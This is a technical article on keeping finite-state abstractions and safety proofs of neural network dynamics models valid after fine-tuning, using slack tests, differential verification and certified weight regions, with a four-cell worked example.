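# Reusing finite abstractions after a neural dynamics model is retrained or fine-tuned

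## Finite abstractions and what a weight update changes

A neural dynamics model is a trained network, x' = f(x, u), that predicts a system's next state x' from its current state x and an action u. The state is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. Engineers use such models when the physics is too complicated to write down or when part of the system is a black box. The possible states form a continuum, so testing cannot cover them all. A finite abstraction divides the state space into finitely many regions, called cells, with an arrow from one cell to another wherever the model might make that step. A computer can then check every path through the resulting graph and prove, for instance, that the system never enters a forbidden region.

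The proof holds for one set of weights. After retraining or fine-tuning, the network may make a transition that is missing from the graph. The graph can always be rebuilt, but this can take a lot of computation. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, mention abstractions with millions of states and billions of transitions. Reusing earlier work for the new model is meant to avoid some of this computation. No published study seems to measure how much of a complete abstraction of a neural dynamics model remains valid after fine-tuning, and most of the relevant experiments concern classifiers, controllers and motion predictors.

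### From the model to the graph

Building a finite abstraction starts with partitioning the state space into cells. The simplest partition is a grid, which divides the range of each coordinate into equal intervals. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid for a simple vehicle with two position coordinates and a heading; ten intervals per coordinate give 1,000 cells. Six coordinates at the same resolution would give a million. The cell boundaries should also fit the property to be proved. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) assumes that every region of interest is an exact union of cells, so that no cell is partly safe and partly unsafe.

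The next step is to find out where each cell can go. The exact set of next states from a cell is usually an awkward shape, and for a neural network computing it exactly is intractable. Tools compute a box around it instead. This successor box encloses all next states that the model can produce from one cell under one action. The transition rule is then:

cell c leads to cell d under action u if the successor box of c under u meets d.

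*A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models* (2024) represents the transitions of a trained network as a Boolean matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if the model can step from region i to region j. Adams and colleagues study models with random noise, so each of their transitions also has lower and upper bounds on its probability.

An abstraction is sound if it contains a transition for every step the model can take. A sound abstraction may also contain extra transitions, because a box is often larger than the set inside it and may touch cells that the model never reaches from c. These spurious transitions add paths that the model cannot follow. A proof about all paths in the abstraction still covers the model's real paths, but it may fail because of a spurious one.

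If the abstraction is missing a transition that the model can make, the check leaves out that behavior, and the proof can succeed even though the model is unsafe. Building transitions from samples carries this risk. In a worked example, Peper and colleagues draw 10,000 random states for their vehicle and record where each one goes. This guarantees, at 95% confidence, only that the unseen transitions account for less than 10% of the probability under uniform sampling.

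If the graph is sound, a safety proof for the graph also holds for the model, by induction. Any starting state x₀ lies in some cell c₀. The next state x₁ lies in the successor box of c₀, so that box intersects the cell containing x₁, and the graph has a transition from c₀ to that cell. The same argument applies at every later step. Every trajectory of the model therefore follows some path in the graph, and if no path reaches a forbidden cell, no trajectory does. Reissig and colleagues proved a general version for systems with controllers and disturbances. The converse can fail because a path to a forbidden cell may be spurious, so a further check is needed to determine whether the model can follow it.

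### A running example with four cells

One example is f(x) = 0.5x + 0.1 on [0, 1], with a single action, so u drops out. The neural network is a single ReLU neuron, which outputs max(0, z), where z = 0.5x + 0.1. Since z is positive on [0, 1], the neuron outputs z unchanged. Dividing [0, 1] into four equal cells gives the following abstraction.

| Cell | States | Successor box | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
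| 1 | 0 to 0.25 | [0.1, 0.225] | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | [0.225, 0.35] | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | [0.35, 0.475] | 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1 | [0.475, 0.6] | 2, 3 |

Two properties follow from the last column. No path enters cell 4 from cells 1 to 3, because cell 4 does not appear in that column. Every path reaches cell 1 or 2 within two steps and stays in those two cells, because cell 4 leads to cell 2 or 3, cell 3 leads only to cell 2, and neither cell 1 nor cell 2 leads to cell 3 or 4.

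If someone built the graph from a few samples and missed the transition from cell 4 to cell 3, the graph would appear to prove that every path is in cell 1 or 2 after one step. That is false because the state 1 moves to 0.6, which lies in cell 3.

The arrow from cell 2 to itself shows the opposite fault. The graph contains a path that stays in cell 2 forever, so we cannot use it to prove that the system eventually reaches cell 1, although the model always does. Peper and colleagues remove such self-loops with a separate certificate. They intersect the cell with the box of its next states, then repeat this on the result until nothing is left. For cell 2 this gives [0.25, 0.35], then [0.25, 0.275], then the empty set, so every trajectory leaves within three steps.

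### How a verifier computes the boxes

In the example, the boxes come from evaluating f at the two ends of each cell. A real network has many neurons that make its output nonlinear, so tools rely on bound propagation, which starts from the ranges of the inputs and computes guaranteed ranges for the outputs. The version that needs the least computation, interval propagation, computes a separate range for each operation, so the result can be too wide when the same quantity occurs twice. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, writes its sample dynamics model as the current state plus a correction computed by a network. Written that way, the running example is x + (0.1 − 0.5x). On cell 3 the first term ranges over [0.5, 0.75] and the bracketed term over [−0.275, −0.15], which add up to [0.225, 0.6].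 The true range is [0.35, 0.475]. The wider box adds transitions from cell 3 to cells 1 and 3, and the self-loop on cell 3 invalidates the two-step proof, even though the model is the same.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss. It works backwards layer by layer to bound the output above and below by linear expressions in the input, so x and −0.5x combine into 0.5x before any range enters the calculation. Only the nonlinear units need approximation. For a ReLU neuron whose input z lies between l and u, the output is exactly z if l ≥ 0 and exactly 0 if u ≤ 0. If the range straddles zero, the output lies above the line αz, for any α between 0 and 1, and below the line u(z − l)/(u − l). The gap between these lines loosens the final bounds, and narrower input ranges shrink it.

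Branch and bound uses that fact. The verifier bounds the output, and wherever the bound is too loose to decide the question, it splits the region and bounds each part again. For example, the verifier can use the loose interval method above to check whether f(x) stays below 0.5 on cell 3, which would rule out the self-loop. The upper bound on the whole cell is 0.6, so the verifier halves the cell. The lower half has a bound of 0.475 and is finished. The upper half has a bound of 0.5375, so the verifier cuts it at 0.6875. Only the top piece still has a bound above 0.5, at 0.50625, and one more cut brings the bounds on both of its parts below 0.5. The record of these splits is called the search tree, and here it has three cuts and four finished pieces.

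Splitting the input region works badly when a network has thousands of inputs, so verifiers for such networks split on neurons instead. One subproblem assumes that a neuron's input z is at least 0, the other assumes z < 0, and the neuron is linear in each. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) note in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that the analysis is exact once every neuron has been split, but this can require up to 2ᵏ subproblems for k neurons. With good heuristics for choosing the next neuron, the verifier usually finishes far sooner.

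This exactness makes a verifier complete. A complete verifier reports "verified" whenever the property holds and otherwise returns a counterexample, whereas one that is only sound may also return no answer. In practice every run has a time limit, and Li and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive when time runs out. This is tolerable when building an abstraction, because the builder can keep any transition the verifier couldn't rule out, though doing so may make the abstraction more conservative. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that a guarantee for a network in exact arithmetic need not hold when the same network runs in floating point.

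### What the first verification leaves behind

A first verification gives the developer artefacts as well as a yes-or-no answer. The table lists them with their counterparts in the running example.

| Artefact | In the example | Refers to the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | The four intervals | No, if the grid is fixed in advance |
| Successor boxes | [0.1, 0.225] and the other three | Yes |
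| Transitions | The six arrows | Yes, through the boxes |
| Intermediate bounds | The range of z on each cell | Yes |
| Search trees | The three cuts of cell 3 | The cuts do not; the bound on each piece does |
| Cells proved safe | Cells 1 to 3, if cell 4 is forbidden | Only through the transitions |

Four cells allow sixteen transitions, of which six are present in the graph and ten are absent. The six present transitions need not be rechecked after an update, because an extra transition never makes the abstraction unsound. The ten absent ones do need rechecking, because each was ruled out using the old weights. For example, if the bias rises from 0.1 to 0.13, the successor box of cell 1 becomes [0.13, 0.255], which extends into cell 2. The old graph has no transition from cell 1 to cell 2, so it is no longer sound.

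Search trees are easier to carry over. Ugare and colleagues point out that a tree of neuron splits depends only on the architecture, so it can be applied to any network with that architecture. The verifier must still compute new bounds at the leaves, and these may be too loose.

How the partition was built determines whether it depends on the model's weights. Adams and colleagues refine their grid where the first results are too uncertain. The refined cells are valid for any model, but their sizes suit the old one, and the new model may need fine cells elsewhere. Reuse is harder when a network also computes the state. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) builds its graph in a compressed space, using an encoder network that turns the original state into fewer numbers, and maps the unsafe and goal regions through that encoder. If training changes the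 encoder, the grid lines can stay where they are while the cells that represent the unsafe region change.

Some methods for adapting models do not change the encoder. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) updates only the part of the model that predicts the next compressed state. Labels on an existing grid should remain valid after such an update, but this is an inference, because the experiments measured planning and prediction error and did not involve a transition graph.

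### A proof about the model and the truth about the world

Proofs on the graph apply only to f and cannot establish whether f describes the real system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a machine's description of a scene that omits a pedestrian. Reasoning from that description can be formally correct and still wrong about the street. According to *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), there is not yet an accepted way to certify in advance how far a particular prediction from a neural dynamics model can be trusted, whereas classical linear reduced-order models routinely came with such certificates.

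Mismatch with the world is also a main reason for changing the weights. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) starts fine-tuning automatically when the difference between predicted and observed outcomes indicates an unfamiliar situation. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) updates far more often. It takes one gradient step, a single small adjustment of the weights, each time it replans, which is up to twenty times per episode in most of its experiments. This nearly doubled the rate of planning success on objects with unfamiliar shapes. However, one episode can then produce up to twenty new models, each of which could fall outside an abstraction built for the first, and the experiments did not test whether this happens.

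Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, concludes that training a system first and verifying it afterwards is too brittle for agents that keep adapting, and proposes continuously maintaining the abstraction as a kind of contract between model and environment. The proposal is a research agenda without a finished algorithm. It covers both the gap between the model and the world and the gap between the old model and the new one, but only the second can be determined by computation on the two networks alone.

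A developer can address that second gap in several ways. The most direct is to test whether the old transitions still cover the new model, by comparing a proved limit on how far its output has moved (a change bound) with the room each successor box has left to grow (its slack). Another is to certify a whole region of weights beforehand and keep training inside it. When properties need fresh proofs, the verifier can start from its old search tree. When some transitions change, repairing the graph and the set of safe cells may be enough. The last resort is to rebuild everything. Papers often present these methods as complementary, and a developer can combine them.

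## Testing whether old transitions still hold

When fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the model's outputs may still land in cells the graph already lists as successors, in which case the old transitions can stay. Checking this requires two numbers for each cell and action. The change bound is a proved upper limit on how far the new model's output can differ from the old model's anywhere in the cell. The slack is how far the old successor box can grow in every direction before it reaches a cell that is not a listed successor. If the change bound is smaller than the slack, the old transitions for that cell and action remain sound.

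To prove this, let B be the old successor box of cell c under action u, δ the change bound and s the slack, with δ < s. For any state x in c, the old output f(x, u) lies in B. The new output f′(x, u) differs from it by at most δ in each coordinate, so it lies in the box that extends B by δ on every side. Since δ < s, this larger box meets only listed cells, so the new output is in one of them. If δ < s for every cell and action, the old graph is sound for the new model, and the safety proofs that use it still hold.

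The region outside the grid must also count as a cell, or a box could grow past the edge undetected. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) includes such a cell in its abstractions and defines a quantity closely related to slack, the largest disturbance that keeps all successors of a given cell and action inside a chosen target set. Slack is the case where the target set consists of the cells already listed. A target set taken from the property to be proved can allow a much larger disturbance. In the running example, the successor box of cell 3 can grow by 0.025 before it meets an unlisted cell, but by 0.275 before it reaches cell 4.

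Their theory concerns disturbances to a known system, but it should also cover a weight update, because the new model equals the old one plus a disturbance no larger than the change bound. *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models* gives a similar condition for the gap between a network and the real system. If a successor box stays inside a single cell when enlarged by the largest possible prediction error, the transition also holds for the real system.

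On a grid, the cells that a box meets form a rectangular block, and the slack is the smallest gap between a face of the box and the matching face of the block. Computing it takes 2n subtractions for n coordinates and doesn't require running the network. No gap can exceed the width of a cell, so the test fails everywhere if the change bound is larger than that. A finer grid makes the graph more precise but leaves less slack.

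More coordinates also make the test harder to pass, because each one adds two gaps and the change bound must not exceed any of them. For a rough estimate, suppose each gap is equally likely to have any size up to the width of a cell, independently of the others. With n coordinates and a change bound of one tenth of that width, a fraction 0.9²ⁿ of the cells would pass, which is 53% for three coordinates and 28% for six. No study seems to have measured the real proportion.

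### When a cell fails

A failed test does not prove that a transition is missing, since the change bound may be too loose. The developer has two fallbacks.

The first method is to enlarge the old successor box by the change bound and add a transition to every cell that the larger box meets. This is sound because the larger box contains every new output. It needs no further computation on the network, but it may add spurious transitions and never removes any. Ait Si and colleagues define the abstraction of a disturbed system in the same way, but they use that abstraction only in their proofs and never build it.

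The other fallback is to recompute the cell by running bound propagation on the new model. The new box is usually tighter than the enlarged one, and it shows which old transitions are no longer needed.

*Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) uses a comparable scheme for a model that keeps learning from data, recomputing a cell's transitions only when new data have sufficiently reduced the model's variance there. An ordinary neural network does not output a variance, and a fall in variance would not show that the old transitions still cover the new outputs. The decision to recompute a fine-tuned network's transitions has to depend on a proved bound on how much its outputs have changed.

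### The running example after an update

In the running example, where f(x) = 0.5x + 0.1, the successor box of cell 1 ends at 0.225. The nearest unlisted cell starts at 0.25, so its slack is 0.025. Cell 3 also has a slack of 0.025, and cells 2 and 4 each have 0.15.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weight from 0.5 to 0.52. The output changes by 0.02x, which is at most 0.02 on the interval. This is below the smallest slack, so one comparison is enough to keep the entire graph.

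If the weight changes to 0.56 instead, the output moves by 0.06x. The largest change anywhere is 0.06, and a test with this single global bound flags cells 1 and 3. But the change is smaller where x is smaller, so separate bounds for each cell give a better result:

| Cell | Slack | Change bound | Test | New successor box | Cells it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.015 | Passes | [0.1, 0.24] | 1 |
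| 2 | 0.15 | 0.03 | Passes | [0.24, 0.38] | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.045 | Fails | [0.38, 0.52] | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 | Passes | [0.52, 0.66] | 3 |

Only cell 3 fails, and it does gain a transition, to itself. The effect on the two safety proofs depends on the rest of the graph. Cell 4's old transition to cell 2 is now spurious, but keeping it doesn't affect soundness.

Enlarging the box of cell 3 by 0.045 gives [0.305, 0.52], which intersects cells 2 and 3, so the fallback finds the right transitions here. But with the global bound, the box of cell 1 grows to [0.04, 0.285], which adds a spurious transition from cell 1 to cell 2.

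A bound that includes the direction of the change is even better. On cell 3, every output rises by 0.03 to 0.045. Adding 0.03 to the lower end of the old box and 0.045 to the upper end gives [0.38, 0.52], which is exactly the new box.

Bounds for each cell don't always help. When the bias changed to 0.13 in the earlier example, every output moved by 0.03, so cells 1 and 3 fail whether the bound is local or global. Control theorists faced the same choice between local and global bounds. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) replaced fixed safety margins, which engineers often set for the worst case, with margins that vary with the state.

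### Bounds from the size of the weight change

In the example the change bound comes from subtracting two formulas. In a deep network, a change in the first layer passes through all the later ones. Let h be the values that enter a layer of the old network, and W the layer's weights, with h′ and W′ for the new network. Then:

W′h′ − Wh = W′(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h

The first term on the right is the change from earlier layers, multiplied by the new weights. The second is the change that this layer adds. Any change in the biases is also added. The ReLU that follows cannot increase the difference.

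The change bounds that require the least computation replace each matrix and vector in this equation with its norm, a single number measuring its size. The change after each layer is at most the norm of W′ times the change before it, plus the norm of W′ − W times the largest size of h on the cell. The developer can reuse the ranges for h computed during the first verification. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the first term is zero and the bound is a single product.

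Changes in early layers are harder to bound tightly, because the bound is multiplied by the norm of every later layer. The product of these norms is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much those layers can magnify a difference in their input. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this product as easy to compute but often far too large, partly because it ignores that the slope of a ReLU is never negative. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) points out that the product grows exponentially with depth, because the norm of a layer is rarely below 1. For example, five later layers of norm 2 multiply the bound on a change in the first layer by 32.

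Some formulas don't use the actual weights at all. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) proves one for ReLU networks whose weights lie between −1 and 1 and whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. For a network with L hidden layers, the outputs differ by at most

(largest change in any weight) × (L + 1) × (p₀ + 1)(p₁ + 1)…(p_L + 1),

where p₀ is the number of inputs and the other p's are the widths of the hidden layers. The running example has one input and one hidden neuron, so the factor is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Changing the weight by 0.02 gives a bound of 0.16, which is larger than the slack of every cell, so all four fail even though none has gained a transition.

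The formula is too loose to be useful for networks of realistic size. For a dynamics model with eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the factor is 3 × 9 × 65 × 65 = 114,075. The formula can then prove a change bound of 0.02 only if no weight moves by more than about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

### Propagating the difference between two networks

Differential verification starts from the same equation but keeps much more of the information in it. It analyzes both networks together and computes a range for the difference between them at every neuron. Bounding each network separately and subtracting the results would lose the fact that both receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. Their separate ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting these gives [−4.1, 4.1]. The true difference is 0.1x, which lies in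 [−0.1, 0.1].

At each ReLU, the tool distinguishes nine cases, according to whether the neuron is always on, always off or undecided in each network. The difference passes through unchanged if the neuron is on in both networks and becomes zero if it is off in both. Most of the other cases need an approximation. When the final bound is too loose, the tool uses branch and bound, splitting the input that most affects the difference between the networks.

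As a basic check, Paulsen and colleagues compared a network with itself. Their tool proved in under a second that the difference was smaller than any tolerance they set. Of two verifiers built for single networks, ReluVal ran for several hours without finishing, and DeepPoly could not prove the result.

Their main experiment used 49 networks and made the second version of each by shortening its weights from 32 to 16 bits. Forty-five of the networks belong to ACAS Xu, a set that advises pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. Each of these has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons. The other four recognise handwritten digits or human activities. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties within a limit of 30 minutes each, and neither of the other tools proved more than 413. On the largest digit network, which has 4,096 hidden neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 cases when every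 pixel could vary by 3 grey levels out of 255.

Undecided neurons cause most of the looseness, because ReluDiff replaces the difference at such a neuron with fixed numbers. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, use sloping bounds that still depend on the input. They also give some undecided neurons a symbol of their own, so that errors can partly cancel in later layers. They show the effect on a small network whose second version has rounded weights:

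| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Bound each network, then subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| With sloping bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| With sloping bounds and extra symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On the 49 earlier networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff. The gain was largest for tight tolerances. With a tolerance of 0.01 on scores between −0.5 and 0.5, NeuroDiff proved the first aircraft property for 41 of 45 networks, compared with 15 for an upgraded ReluDiff. This tolerance is a tenth of the cell width on a grid with ten intervals per coordinate, so bounds this tight could be useful for testing slack. But shortening the weights is a very mild change, and fine-tuning may move the outputs much further.

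VeryDiff is a stronger test of the approach because its benchmarks include networks that were trained further. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) made the second network by pruning, which removes weights, and in some cases then trained it again. Their tool describes sets of values as zonotopes, each defined by a centre plus directions that are each multiplied by a variable between −1 and 1. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. The three share variables, which preserves the link between the two networks from layer to layer.

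The relevant property for a dynamics model is ε-equivalence, meaning that two networks' outputs for the same input differ by less than a set amount ε. VeryDiff proved it in 150 aircraft cases and 352 digit cases, while the general verifier α,β-CROWN proved it in 121 and 175. On the aircraft cases that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically about 15 times faster. In a separate comparison, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 169 aircraft cases and 457 digit cases, while NeuroDiff did so in 121 and 410.

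How much differential reasoning helps depends on the property being checked and the size of the update. It slowed VeryDiff down when the tool was checking whether two classifiers always choose the same label. That matters little for successor boxes, which depend on numerical outputs. A more serious limit is that the speedup may shrink as the old and new weights move further apart and approximation errors build up over the layers.

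Later work has extended the method in several directions, though not to transition graphs:

- Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, compare two different inputs to the same network. They handle networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a layer, while the previous best method reached 15 neurons in total.
- Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, bound the error from replacing a network's activation functions with polynomials. Their method covers convolutional layers and smooth activations such as GELU, which VeryDiff's original ReLU rules do not.
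- *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) combines difference bounds with branch and bound. Splitting can help because the difference vanishes wherever a neuron is off in both runs.

### Reusing bounds inside the network

Another way to keep old results is to check the network layer by layer. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, start from a proof that every input in one set gives an output in a safe set. During that proof, the verifier stores a set of possible values for the neurons in each layer, here called S₁, S₂ and so on. After fine-tuning, the old proof still holds if three conditions are met:

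1. The new first layer maps every allowed input into S₁.
2. Each later layer maps the stored set before it into the stored set after it.
3. The last layer maps the final stored set into the safe outputs.

Each condition involves only one layer, so separate computers can check them in parallel. The verifier can also skip some of the stored sets. For a six-layer network, it could keep only S₂ and S₄ and check three blocks of two layers each. These checks are harder, but they may succeed where single-layer checks fail, because an exact analysis of two layers together is often tighter than two approximations in a row.

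If only one layer fails, Cheng and Yan enlarge its stored set and propagate the larger set through the following layers. Once the result fits inside a later layer's stored set, the rest of the old proof applies. In the worst case it never fits, and the whole network needs a new proof.

They also reuse network abstractions, which are simpler networks whose outputs cover those of the original. If the same simpler network also covers the fine-tuned one, the old safety proof still holds. They reuse Lipschitz constants only when the set of inputs grows and the weights stay the same. A Lipschitz constant for the old network does not by itself provide a bound for the new one.

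Cheng and Yan's case study was a one-tenth-scale model car that followed a track by camera. A network turned each image into a point for the car to steer towards. They kept the image-processing part of the network fixed during fine-tuning and verified only the layers after it. They fine-tuned the network four times in succession. The safety property held each time, and the new checks took 37.52%, 4.19%, 4.68% and 8.52% of the original verification time. The first saving was smaller because the original proof had been quick. Their headline figure of 0.16% comes from a case where only the input set changed.

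These percentages count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total computation may be smaller. The experiment also used only one network, which had a single output. In a finite abstraction, the same method would treat each cell as an input set and its listed successors as the safe outputs. If the method stored a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, a network with 300 hidden neurons would require about 600 numbers per cell and action, compared with one for the slack test.

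### When the test saves computation

For a single cell, bounding the change with differential verification can take as much computation as finding a new successor box. VeryDiff has to bound the outputs of both networks to bound their difference, so it computes the new successor box along the way, and the developer could use that box instead. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff also compute ranges for both networks. No known method avoids this problem efficiently in every case, since deciding ε-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as is ordinary verification.

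The test can save work when one change bound covers many cells. For instance, recomputing the vehicle grid of Peper and colleagues would require computing 1,000 boxes for each action. If the update is small, a single bound for the whole state space might make most of those computations unnecessary. Where cells fail the test, the developer can divide the region and compute tighter bounds for its parts.

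This saves no work in the running example. After the change to 0.56, the developer would need five bounds (one for the whole interval, one for each half, and one each for cells 1 and 3), compared with four new boxes. Any saving would have to come from large grids where big regions pass at once, and no study seems to have measured how often that happens.

Norm bounds can be worth computing even for single cells. The norms of the weight changes are the same for every cell, and the ranges of values inside the old network are already available, so each cell takes only a few multiplications. The bounds work best when fine-tuning changes only the last layer or two. A related method puts a range around every weight and computes bounds that hold for all networks within those ranges, so one computation can cover many updates.

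The test may also help when the old box took a lot of computation to find. With the running example written as x + (0.1 − 0.5x), interval propagation gave a loose box for cell 3 that took several splits to tighten. After the update to 0.56, it gives [0.27, 0.63], although the true range is [0.38, 0.52]. The difference between the models is easier to bound because the x they share cancels, leaving 0.06x, and one pass gives the exact range [0.03, 0.045]. Adding this to the tight old box gives the tight new box without any new splits.

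The example in NeuroDiff shows a similar effect in a network with two hidden layers. The symbolic bounds for the original network alone are nearly 24 wide, from about −9.6 to 14.1, while the final bound on the difference is less than 3 wide. A difference bound can therefore be much more precise than a new box from a single pass, though it may take more computation.

Each test uses up part of the slack. After a second update, the developer must either compare the newest model with the original one or add the two change bounds. After many updates, the sum may exceed the slack. Recomputing a cell restores an accurate box, from which the developer can measure the slack again.

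## Certifying a region of weights and keeping updates inside it

Before training resumes, a developer can also work out how much the weights can change without invalidating the graph. The result is a certified weight region, a set of weights that all provably satisfy a stated property. If the property is that the old transitions cover the model's behavior, the graph stays sound after any update that ends inside the region.

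Checking an update then only requires comparing each new weight with its lower and upper limits. A dynamics model with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and six outputs has 5,126 weights and biases, so the check takes about 10,000 comparisons, no matter how many cells the graph has. Finding a region large enough for useful training is the hard part.

### Interval networks

An interval network is a network whose weights are ranges, so that one computation covers every network within those ranges. The running example has two parameters, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, and the procedure has three steps:

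1. Replace each parameter with a range. With a margin of 0.01 on either side, the weight becomes [0.49, 0.51] and the bias [0.09, 0.11].
2. Propagate the ranges through the network for each cell. On cell 3, x lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so the weight times x is at least 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245 and at most 0.51 × 0.75 = 0.3825. Adding the bias gives [0.335, 0.4925]. The ReLU leaves this range unchanged because it is positive.
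3. Compare the box with the graph. This one lies inside cell 2, the only listed successor of cell 3.

The table shows the results for all four cells, with a wider margin for comparison.

| Cell | Listed successors | Box, margin 0.01 | Cells it meets | Box, margin 0.03 | Cells it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [0.09, 0.2375] | 1 | [0.07, 0.2625] | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | [0.2125, 0.365] | 1, 2 | [0.1875, 0.395] | 1, 2 |
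| 3 | 2 | [0.335, 0.4925] | 2 | [0.305, 0.5275] | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | [0.4575, 0.62] | 2, 3 | [0.4225, 0.66] | 2, 3 |

With the margin of 0.01, every box leads only to successors already listed in the old graph, so the graph is sound for any weight and bias in the two ranges. If training changes them to 0.507 and 0.094, the developer can keep the graph without computing any new boxes.

A margin of 0.03 would allow more change, but it widens the boxes so much that those of cells 1 and 3 meet unlisted cells. Each box has to cover the case where both parameters reach their upper limits together, even if training never produces that combination. If both parameters have the same margin, the largest that works here is about 0.014.

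In deeper networks the widths build up from layer to layer, as change bounds do. Suppose a weight lies within r of w and its input lies within s of z. Their product then lies within

|w|s + r|z| + rs

of wz. The first term comes from the range of the input, the second from the range of the weight, and the third from both together.

Tighter methods keep track of how the weight ranges and the inputs jointly affect later layers. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) describes a verifier that does this with star sets, each defined by a centre, a list of directions and linear limits on how far to go along each direction. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers, where the weights of one layer could vary by 0.2%, the verifier proved the classification of 69 out of 100 images, compared with 13 for an older method.

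The output range of the varying layer is exact only if no other layer varies and the input is a single point. A successor box is computed from a whole cell of inputs, and fine-tuning often changes every layer, so an abstraction would have to use the approximate version. The computation also grows with the number and width of the layers that vary.

### Interval weights during repeated updates

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) includes an early test of interval networks on a changing model. The model was a four-layer network, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, that predicted a person's next three velocities from the last three. Wei and Liu divided the inputs into 250 regions and checked whether the predicted speeds and accelerations stayed within fixed limits over 100 consecutive training updates.

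Wei and Liu compared full verification with several kinds of reuse. Coverage in the table is the share of randomly sampled inputs that fall in a verified region.

| Layers updated | Method | Mean time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Full verification | 11.55 s | 93.70% |
| All | Reuse the division of the inputs | 3.904 s | 93.67% |
| All | Also use interval weights | 0.434 s | 93.14% |
| Last only | Full verification | 11.402 s | 94.38% |
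| Last only | Reuse the division of the inputs | 3.944 s | 93.69% |
| Last only | Also use interval weights | 0.375 s | 93.67% |
| Last only | Also reuse results for the unchanged layers | 0.121 s | 93.67% |

The largest change per update step was about 0.0005, and the ranges were five times as large. When a weight left its range, the method built a new interval network around the current weights.

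It is unclear whether the reported times include this construction. Wei and Liu say that it can be time-consuming and propose running it in the background on parallel processes, but their table gives only an average computation time. The 0.434 s figure is a ninth of 3.904 s, so if the times include construction, they would fit one new interval network about every nine updates. That is plausible, since a weight moving at the maximum rate in one direction would leave its range after five updates. If the times exclude construction, the saving in total computation is smaller than it looks.

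The factor of five came from a separate experiment with ranges up to twenty times the largest change. At around five times, verification time had already fallen a lot and coverage had barely dropped, with 400, 500 and 600 input regions alike. The speedup shrank when the weights changed faster. On an image classifier, reusing the division and adding interval weights reduced the mean time from 74.773 s to 7.788 s.

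The set-up resembles a finite abstraction, with input regions in place of cells and output limits in place of listed successors. But the limits were generous, allowing predicted speeds up to 5 when input speeds stayed below 1. A transition graph usually leaves much less room, because a successor box may be close to an unlisted cell. The same ranges could therefore fail for many cells, and the experiment does not show how many.

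### Searching for a large safe region

Wei and Liu set their ranges according to the updates they expected. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead search for the largest region that preserves a property. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected set T of weights that contains the current ones and satisfies

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

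where φ measures the error of a network with weights θ′ on input x with correct answer y, and δ is the highest acceptable average. The current weights alone form such a domain, but this would rule out any update.

Finding the largest domain of any shape is intractable, so the method uses simpler shapes. The main one is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. It computes the box as follows:

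1. Start with a box that contains the trained weights.
2. Use interval propagation on held-out examples to bound the worst average error anywhere in the box. For each example, this takes at most four times the computation of running the network normally.
3. Adjust the limits by gradient steps to maximise size(T) + λ(δ − error bound). The multiplier λ rises when the error bound exceeds δ, which makes further growth less attractive.
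4. Certify the final box with the actual accuracy, because the gradient steps need a smooth substitute for it.

Training can then use any data and any algorithm, provided that each step ends by projecting the weights back into the box. The projection sets any weight outside its limits to the nearest limit. In the running example, if an update moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.56, the projection sets it to 0.51.

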